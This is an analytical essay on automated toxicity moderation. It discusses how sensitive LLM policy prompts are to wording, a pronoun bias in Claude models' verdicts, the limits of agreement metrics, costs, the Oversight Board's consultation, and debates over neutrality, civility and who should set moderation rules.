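Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested how much a policy's wording affects a model's accuracy. With moderators from a music platform, they compiled 2,115 playlist requests, each labelled as acceptable or as breaking one policy. They then had GPT-4o-mini classify the requests using several versions of the policies with nearly the same meaning. Accuracy was highest with a version that used bullet points and sections, and lowest with a wordy version.

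Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had average accuracies of 78.90% and 78.97%, yet they led to different verdicts on some of the same requests. A platform that compared only the accuracies would have no reason to prefer either version, but its choice would change the decisions some users get. The same thing happened with classifiers that differed only in their random seed.

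In a separate test, adding new facts and examples to the policies raised accuracy on average, though the effect varied by type of violation. Extra words seem to have lowered accuracy only when they added no information.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may be less sensitive to a policy's wording, though *Case as Judge* (November 2026) still reports that minor changes in wording or presentation can change decisions about the same content. It proposes judging content by comparing it with past cases. When the policy changes, the site relabels the cases without changing the models. This avoids the wording problem but requires labelled examples again, and somebody has to decide those cases.

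### What the word "you" does to a verdict

Yue found that Claude Haiku and six other language models too often flag harmless comments that contain "you". This fault has little to do with the policy's wording. The pattern held even among comments of similar length. Because such comments might also be more quarrelsome, Yue changed the pronouns and had the models judge the comments again to test whether the word itself was responsible.

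The table shows how often two Claude models flagged comments that fewer than 20% of annotators had called toxic. "Deep replies" are at least two levels down in a thread, and "first comments" start a thread.

| Change | Haiku, before | Haiku, after | Sonnet, before | Sonnet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" to "they", deep replies | 28.4% | 19.5% | 33.6% | 21.9% |
| "You" to "they", first comments | 22.7% | 19.9% | 21.9% | 18.1% |
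| "They" to "you", deep replies | 9.8% | 14.6% | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| "They" to "you", first comments | 17.0% | 22.1% | 17.6% | 23.6% |

Swapping pronouns by rule can produce odd sentences, so Yue also had Sonnet paraphrase the comments in the same tone, once with "you" and once in the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the deep replies when they used "you" and 18.1% when they used the third person.

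Some of these verdicts are easy to defend. Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" but accepted the same sentence when "they" replaced "you". No annotator had called the original toxic, although it is plainly an insult. Under a rule against attacking other participants, that substitution should change the verdict.

But missed insults can't explain the whole pattern. Yue asked Haiku about abuse on Reddit and personal attacks on Wikipedia, using questions that matched what the annotators had labelled. Haiku still flagged acceptable comments containing "you" more often than those without it, by 5.4 percentage points on Reddit and 7.8 on Wikipedia. In conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless messages address the other party anyway, the word made no difference.

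The pronouns also explain most of the false increase in toxicity that Haiku reported deeper in a thread. Rewriting every "you" in a sample of 60,668 comments removed 67% of the increase. For exchanges where the comment or its parent addressed someone, rewriting the pronouns in both removed only 25% when Haiku was given both comments. With the parent comment included, Haiku seems to react to the back-and-forth of an argument as well as to the pronoun.

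Adding a line to the prompt to correct an error can make the error worse. When Yue told Haiku that addressing someone is not by itself toxic, the false increase rose from 1.24 to about 1.50 percentage points per level of reply. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised it to 2.07. Eight labelled examples slightly improved Haiku's agreement with the annotators but also made the false increase steeper. So editors can't assume that a clause will have its intended effect, even when the model follows most instructions well.

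### Why agreement with people doesn't reveal the bias

A careful site would compare the model's verdicts with human labels before using it. Haiku would have done badly on this check, with a kappa of about 0.25 against the majority vote, compared with 0.43 for a single annotator. The site would have learned from the low score that something was wrong, but not that the word "you" was involved.

A better score might not have revealed it either. Yue gives an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. A model catches 80% of the toxic comments everywhere, but wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones at the top of a thread and one percentage point more at each level below. It would be about 91% accurate, with a kappa of 0.58. It would also report that toxicity rises from 12.5% at the top to 17.9% at the bottom:

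- top: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5%
- bottom: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 11% = 17.9%

Accuracy and kappa measure how many errors a model makes, but not which comments it gets wrong. Yue proves that even a model with a kappa of 0.9 on these news comments could show toxicity falling by 1.30 points per level or rising by 1.65. In practice, models that agreed better with the annotators usually had smaller errors in this trend. That pattern did not hold among the seven language models after Yue adjusted each to flag as many comments as the annotators did. The two Claude models then agreed best with the annotators but exaggerated the increase most.

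A site can check for a suspected error by choosing test comments that would reveal it. If it suspects that the word "you" makes the model flag acceptable comments, it could label 200 acceptable comments that contain the word and 200 that don't, and compare how often the model flags each set. This only works for errors that somebody has thought of. The only commercial models Yue tested were Haiku and Sonnet, and the five open models had smaller errors, so the exact figures won't carry over to other systems.

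### Who writes the policy, and who checks the verdicts?

Perspective learned what counts as toxic largely from crowd workers' impressions of rudeness. With a policy prompt, whoever writes the prompt decides instead. Palla and colleagues warn that engineers who think they are only tidying the text may change how a platform enforces its rules, while policy experts may not know how a model will respond to their wording. They also fear that prompt writers will come to prefer rules a model can apply easily. "No insults" is easier to apply than "no insults, except between regulars who are teasing each other", but a football forum may well want the exception.

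In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), a language model with a search engine drafts a detailed policy from a short definition. This could help a volunteer who runs a small forum, as long as they read the draft and cut the rules that don't fit.

A site still needs human labels, because comparing the model's decisions with people's is the main way to check whether it applies the policy as intended. A few hundred labels may be enough, where training a classifier would have taken many thousands, and the site's own moderators can provide them. Their reading of a vague clause then counts as the correct one. For example, the model was right to accept the climate comment under the first policy if "a particular participant" means only someone named in the comment, but it may have been wrong if the phrase includes anyone the writer is replying to.

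A language model with a written policy also has a threshold for calling a comment toxic, often one that nobody chose. Yue gave the models the same question and definitions as the annotators. The annotators' majority called 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Haiku flagged 22%, Sonnet 27% and the open model Qwen2.5-7B 57%. A newspaper that switched from Haiku to Sonnet without changing its policy would flag about five more comments in every hundred. By the annotators' labels, only about 22% of the comments that Haiku flagged were toxic.

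Haiku could also answer "very toxic", but it gave that answer for only 0.9% of the comments, and flagging just those caught only 6% of the toxic ones. Asking the model for a rating from 0 to 100 gives the site more cutoffs to choose from.

Palla and colleagues recommend a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to a prompt and the reason for it. Small edits can change verdicts, so the record should include them too. Palla and colleagues worry that documenting each one would be a burden, but software can store old versions automatically, so people only need to explain and test the changes. The record should also include the model's version, as Hartmann and colleagues ask of any successor to Perspective.

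### What a site gains and what it pays

Perspective was free and, according to Hartmann and colleagues, responded within about 100 milliseconds. Suppose a language model costs $0.10 per million tokens (the pieces of text that companies charge for), and a policy and a comment together come to 1,500 tokens. A newspaper with 12,000 comments a day would pay $1.80 a day. At Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day, the bill would be $75,000 a day, or about $27 million a year. Most of this pays for processing the same policy with every comment, so software that stores the processed policy can cut the bill. Cost is hardly an objection for a newspaper, but it gives a large platform a strong reason to screen comments with a cheap classifier first.

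Speed matters most for warnings that appear before someone posts. A model that writes out its reasoning will often take longer than the 300 milliseconds Coral's plugin allows. Comments in a moderator's queue can wait a few seconds.

The best argument for policy prompts is that they let a small community set its own rule. A forum with 50 active members will never produce enough labelled comments to train a classifier, but its owner can write "insults about football are fine, insults about families are not" in a minute. Discourse is moving its customers to language models for this reason. Earlier studies reviewed by Mazzoni and Failla found that policy prompts gave useful results but worked better for some rules and communities than others, so the owner should test the rule on some old posts before using it.

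Explanations are another advantage, but a more limited one. A classifier returns only a score, such as 0.85, whereas a language model can name the policy clause that a comment broke, so the commenter can argue that the clause doesn't apply. But the reason a model gives may not be what produced the verdict. If Haiku flagged a reply because of its pronouns and called it "confrontational", the commenter couldn't tell that the pronouns were the cause. Palla and colleagues add that after a bad decision it can be hard to tell whether the fault lies in the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or the combination.

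Trained classifiers are more consistent than language models. When Yue had Haiku judge the 60,668 comments a second time with the same prompt, 2.4% of the verdicts changed. At a newspaper with 12,000 comments a day, that would be almost 300 verdicts a day that change between runs. Two human annotators disagree more often than that, but a site can avoid this randomness by keeping its trained classifier.

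### The Oversight Board's consultation

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI models for moderation, and said they would catch more violations and cover 98% of the languages people use online. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, cautiously welcomed the plan in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They hoped for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations, and less exposure of human reviewers to horrific content. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and objected to language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms" without human rights at their core. They asked Meta to publish the results of its tests.

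The Oversight Board opened a public consultation on 1 October 2026. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how well the models work in languages with little training data, and how outsiders should audit them. It also asks what users should be told and how they should be able to appeal. The Board will draw on the answers, and on what it has learned from early access to Meta's new system, to write guidance for the whole industry. That access is confidential, so the guidance will be much more useful to outsiders if the Board can publish error rates as well as principles.

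CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, submitted an example of coded language in an Instagram video that celebrated the Holocaust and used a juice box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" sounds similar. A policy prompt has a clear advantage here, since a platform can add the emoji the day somebody explains it, without first collecting training examples. But the platform also has to specify when the emoji just means a juice box, and it can't list codes its staff haven't noticed.

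As of early December 2026, the Board had not published its report.

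## Can a toxicity classifier be neutral about acceptable speech?

Jigsaw listed "topic neutrality" among the five values behind Perspective. In its strongest form, this means that people may discuss any subject and hold any opinion about it, and that the score depends only on how they express themselves. On this view, "Abortion is murder" and "Abortion is a right" should both score low, and both should score high if the writer adds "you moron". Jigsaw lets each site decide what to do with the scores, so one can delete the ruder versions while another publishes them.

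Perspective's early scores were far from topic-neutral. Quartz's *Alphabet's hate-fighting AI doesn't understand hate yet* reported scores of 72% for "Jews are human" and 70% for "I think you're being racist", but only 18% for "some races are inferior to others". Jigsaw treated such results as errors and reduced some of them in later versions, so these scores don't rule out topic neutrality as an aim.

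Deciding what the score should measure is harder. Jigsaw wrote in its slides for Data Council that Perspective aims to classify the "emotional impact of language", and impact depends on the subject and the reader. A polite argument against letting gay couples adopt may leave most readers calm but make a gay father leave the discussion. The comment should score low if the score measures tone, and high if it measures the effect on him. A developer who wants to be neutral between topics has to choose tone, which makes the score much less useful for predicting who will leave.

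### Unequal burdens without any errors

Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Content Moderation* that even a perfectly accurate classifier would affect groups unequally. They make the point briefly, but as an argument against neutrality it needs five steps:

1. A classifier has to apply some particular definition of offence.
2. People reasonably disagree about what is offensive, partly along group lines.
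3. Groups also differ in how they talk and in the abuse they receive.
4. So even a classifier that applies its definition without error will remove more of what some groups write, or protect some groups less.
5. A tool that does this isn't neutral about acceptable speech.

Some tools allow more than one definition of toxicity. Perspective offered several attributes, and jury learning lets a site choose whose reactions count. But in a shared thread, a site must show or hide each comment for everyone, so it has to use one definition for each decision.

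The evidence that annotators disagree is strong. Kumar and colleagues found that five annotators all gave the same rating to only 15% of comments. The evidence that people disagree along group lines is weaker and mostly concerns particular comments, such as those about gay people. No survey can show which disagreements are reasonable, because unreasonable views also produce disagreement, as with the few annotators who saw nothing wrong with open hatred.

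The evidence on drag queens' friendly insults supports the third premise, but the evidence on African-American English is more mixed. These studies can't test the fourth step directly because they examined imperfect classifiers, so their results mix the classifiers' errors with the effects of the definition.

An invented example separates the two. Suppose two groups each post 1,000 comments on a site. Group A posts 80 insults and 20 polite comments arguing that the other group shouldn't be allowed to vote. Group B posts 20 insults and 80 of the polite kind. The classifier makes no mistakes under any of these rules:

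| What the site bans | Removed from group A | Removed from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 80 | 20 |
| Arguments against equal rights | 20 | 80 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

The last row shows that the burdens can be equal, so Gorwa and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call unequal effects inevitable. But the burdens are equal only because I chose convenient numbers, and the combined rule treats "you idiot" and "your people shouldn't vote" as equally serious.

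Gorwa and colleagues describe how Facebook once tried to treat all racial categories equally, but left subcategories such as "black children" without protection against hate speech. A classifier could have applied that rule perfectly and still allowed hate speech against black children.

Any rule burdens the people who break it, and a ban on threats isn't unfair just because some groups make more threats. Political philosophers distinguish neutrality of effect, which almost no rule achieves, from neutrality of justification, which requires reasons that don't depend on favouring one way of life. A ban on threats can be neutral in justification, but a ban on swearing between friends probably can't, because it mainly serves people who dislike swearing.

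*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2025) proposes a measurable standard for AI answers on controversial topics. A neutral answer is one that the same percentage of people on each side would call fair to their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible. A site could apply this standard to its moderation rules. If 80% of one side and 40% of the other approve of rule X, while 55% of each approve of rule Y, the site would choose Y, even though X has more supporters when the sides are equally large. The site would still have to decide which groups count as sides, and if one side wants to harass the other, requiring equal approval gives the harassers far too much say.

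### Justified anger and polite contempt

Critics of civility object that rules about tone can punish people who are angry for good reason and let calm bigotry through. Motherboard's *Google's Anti-Bullying AI Mistakes Civility for Decency* (2017) reported that Perspective scored "This is awesome" at 3% for toxicity and the same sentence with a swear word at 98%, while "women are not as smart as men" scored 4%.

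Oh and Downey (2024), in *Does Algorithmic Content Moderation Promote Democratic Discourse?*, contrast two views of civility. The philosopher John Rawls considered civility a duty to listen to others and accommodate their views where reasonable. The sociologist Norbert Elias thought elites used the conventions of civility to exclude people. Oh and Downey favour Elias's view and distinguish incivility, which is a style of speech, from intolerance, which denies other people equal political standing. They want classifiers to detect intolerance, not incivility.

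They then tested Perspective on more than 1.8 million Irish tweets about abortion from 2018 and more than 6 million American ones from 2020. In both countries, it gave higher toxicity scores to tweets by women and by supporters of abortion rights. It also missed many misogynistic, transphobic and homophobic tweets that used polite language or humour. They used software to guess users' gender, and word lists to classify incivility and intolerance. Word lists are a crude way to find polite intolerance, so it is uncertain how much Perspective missed.

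*Deliberative Qualities of Online Abortion Discourse* (Oh, Elayan and Sykora) found that incivility and intolerance in the same two national debates came largely from opponents of abortion. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that supporters of abortion rights got higher scores because Perspective equates toxicity with incivility. Supporters may have sworn more without attacking anyone, or a few very uncivil accounts may have dominated the other side. The difference in scores is therefore weak evidence that Perspective penalised justified anger.

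Which political side is more affected also varies. Törnberg and Chueri (2025) studied nearly 18 million tweets by members of parliament in 17 countries and found that toxicity was associated with radical-right parties and with parties in opposition. A site that removed politicians' toxic tweets would probably remove more from those parties. Neither result proves that a classifier is politically biased, because one side may really be ruder. But opposition parties often have more to complain about, which partly supports the civility critique. If that critique justifies protecting angry outsiders in general, it also justifies protecting radical-right politicians.

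Better models can fix part of the problem. "Women are not as smart as men" is disrespectful, so a classifier that lets it through is wrong by Jigsaw's own definition. Detoxify scored that sentence much higher. Kumar and colleagues also found political attacks in 17% of the 100 comments that Perspective underrated most, and better training might reduce that type of error too.

A more accurate classifier would still label a resident's comment toxic for calling a company's managers cowards after they poisoned the water, because Jigsaw's definition makes no exception for deserved anger. The alternative proposed by Oh and Downey, a classifier for intolerance, would allow the comment but would not be topic-neutral. It would have to judge which opinions deny people equal standing, and in an abortion debate each side may accuse the other of doing so. Oh and Downey also want the classifier to consider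 the speaker's identity, which a site would have to ask for or guess.

Rieder and Skop see value in two views of civility, that its rules can force people to accept injustice quietly and that they can protect people from humiliation.

### Abuse silences people too

A site that leaves abuse up also affects who gets to speak, as the women targeted in Gamergate told Jigsaw. Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, makes this point as part of a broader case that moderation is a moral duty. Howard argues that platforms have an especially strict duty not to amplify users' wrongful speech, because amplifying it makes them complicit.

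This is a strong argument for removing threats and stopping harassment campaigns, but it covers only wrongful speech, which is a much narrower category than toxic speech. It gives a football forum little reason to remove "you absolute muppet". There was also no sign that ordinary users spoke up more in the experiment that hid toxic posts from people's feeds. The reply shows that leaving everything up isn't neutral, but not that removing comments by toxicity score is neutral.

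A separate free-speech objection to automated removal is that its errors could discourage political dissent. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this argument using the example of YouTube's algorithm, which flagged popular chess channels for hate speech in 2021. In a later experiment, more than 80% of the flagged chess content was harmless. But hate speech is presumably so rare on chess channels that even a fairly good classifier would have low precision there, so the figure is weak evidence of how often classifiers wrongly flag political discussions.

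Some people would object to removing comments even if the classifier made no errors. Franks, in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes a strong version of the "digital public square" view, which holds that exclusion by a large platform can harm democratic debate at least as much as exclusion by the government. This objection applies much less to a warning or a reader's own filter, because the writer can still publish the comment. Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues distinguish incivility, intolerance and violent threats in *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, and report limited public demand for moderation. That is a reason to be careful about removing rude comments, but a threat isn't acceptable just because few people want it removed.

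### One tool on many sites

Many sites may end up with the same norms even if each is free to choose its own. Rieder and Skop worry about this because newspapers around the world used Perspective's models, and each model contains choices about what healthy conversation looks like. A fault in a shared classifier can affect writers on every site that uses it, many more people than a harsh moderator at one newspaper could affect.

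Rieder and Skop also worry about publishers' dependence on Google. Publishers already rely on Google for readers and advertising income, and those that use Perspective also rely on it for moderation, while their journalists are supposed to hold Google to account. In 2021, Rieder and Skop asked what would happen if Google stopped the project, which it will now do at the end of December.

But they argue that a scoring service, which leaves the attribute, threshold and action to each site, allows much more freedom than a large platform's hidden system. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) cites an investigation that found Instagram had hidden comments and demoted nongraphic images of war without telling users. People can't easily contest a decision they don't know about. Someone who gets a warning from Coral at least knows that the software flagged the comment.

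A site can change its threshold, but not how the classifier ranks comments. Any threshold low enough to catch the polite insult to women also caught the enthusiastic swearing. A site that disagreed with the ranking needed another attribute, a different classifier or human review. Policy prompts give sites more control over the rule, but sites that use the same language model still have to deal with its faults, such as Haiku's tendency to flag comments containing "you".

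Rieder and Skop suggest that industry alliances, public institutions or civil society groups could run moderation services, so that sites could choose among several models and providers. This would reduce dependence on one company, though sites in small languages might still have little choice because training data is scarce.

Gorwa and colleagues worry that a classifier's rules would be harder to question if it worked very well. Few people think about how their email provider defines spam as long as the filter is convenient. Facebook could say that it proactively removed 99.6% of terrorist propaganda, but that figure covered only material related to Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and the question of which other groups count as terrorists remained open. Perspective's public errors were embarrassing, but they kept people arguing about its definition of toxicity.

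### Before and after a comment is posted

*A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) reports on four workshops in which 18 people were asked to imagine a phone keyboard that responds to toxic messages as someone types. The participants were design researchers, experts on online abuse, content moderators, and people who had sent toxic messages and regretted it. None of them used a working keyboard, so the workshops can identify possible problems but not how common they would be.

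A warning before posting leaves the decision to the writer. According to an evaluation of Twitter's prompts that Warner and colleagues cite, users deleted 9% of the tweets that triggered a prompt and revised 22%. The free-speech objection to warnings is much weaker than the objection to removal. But a keyboard with such warnings built in could also bring moderation into private chats on services such as WhatsApp, where no moderator reads the messages.

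Warner and colleagues also fear that people will gradually change how they speak to satisfy the classifier. Warnings are meant to deter threats, but something is lost when a drag queen stops joking with friends because every joke triggers one. No comment has been removed, so she has nothing to appeal and researchers have nothing to count. Considerate people would probably be affected most, since they are more likely to take a warning seriously.

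People who want to cause harm might even enjoy the score. One moderator imagined them competing over "who can be the most hateful with a percentage score", and another expected them to share screenshots. Warner and colleagues therefore suggest showing a simple label instead of a percentage, and perhaps calling a message "inappropriate" rather than "toxic". Writers would learn less about how the system rated their message, but would also find it harder to use the tool to practise getting past a site's filter.

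A warning can also make an insult worse. If the recipient knows that the keyboard warns people about toxic messages, an insult may look more deliberate because the sender seems to have ignored the warning.

Once a message is posted, a moderator can consider context that a keyboard can't easily take into account. One participant said that abuse becomes much more hateful when hundreds of people each send the same person three messages a month, even if no single message is extreme. Another objected to treating "men are trash" and "women are trash" alike, given "centuries of misogyny". By the time a moderator acts, the message may already have harmed readers. Removing it also overrides the writer's choice to post it, so the site owes the writer a reason and a way to appeal.

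### Who should decide?

The company that builds the classifier has the data and technical expertise, but the people whose speech it judges never gave it authority over them. The company also has a stake in how it describes the problem. Iyer, Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie argue that the word "toxic" lets platforms appear to diagnose a problem without taking responsibility for it. I think companies should explain and defend their definitions, but doing so doesn't entitle them to the final say.

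A site's moderators usually know its community better than outsiders do, and people who dislike a small forum's rules can often go elsewhere. The strongest objection to local control is that moderators may use it against people who disagree with them. In *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media feeds echo chambers*, the University of Michigan reports that some Reddit moderators remove comments in a politically biased way and says the bias isn't limited to one side. Local control can also protect abuse, because a racist forum could train its classifier to accept racism. And leaving is much harder when a single platform dominates public discussion.

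Members of groups that suffer abuse can recognise insults that others miss, but they disagree with one another, and it is often unclear who may speak for the group. The power to have comments removed also attracts people who want to misuse it. Warner and colleagues cite activists who used reporting tools to close porn performers' Instagram accounts, and political groups that had rivals' Facebook content removed. It seems safer to involve affected groups in writing and testing the rules than to let any group veto individual comments.

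The people involved have to see real examples. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, point out that people may not know how they want to balance accuracy and fairness until they see how a system performs under different trade-offs. A builder could show people how the classifier labels the same 100 comments under three settings and ask which mistakes they find hardest to accept.

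Individual users have the best claim to decide what appears on their own screens, but their choices can't determine what other people see, including posts that put those users in danger.

A democratic legislature can make rules that bind everyone, but governments may use speech laws to silence their critics. Legal pressure can also encourage platforms to remove too much. Gorwa and colleagues describe a European code of conduct that committed companies to take down hateful speech within 24 hours. They also report that automated counter-terrorism systems removed thousands of YouTube videos documenting atrocities in Syria, which shows how much harm mistaken removals can do.

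In the United States, the Constitution limits what the law can require of platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but said that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. Dawood (2025) argues that the decision implicitly raises the question of what makes an environment for political speech work well. Lawmakers can require basic safeguards without agreeing on an answer or deciding how rude users may be to each other. For example, they can make a large platform tell writers why it removed their comments and let them appeal to a person.
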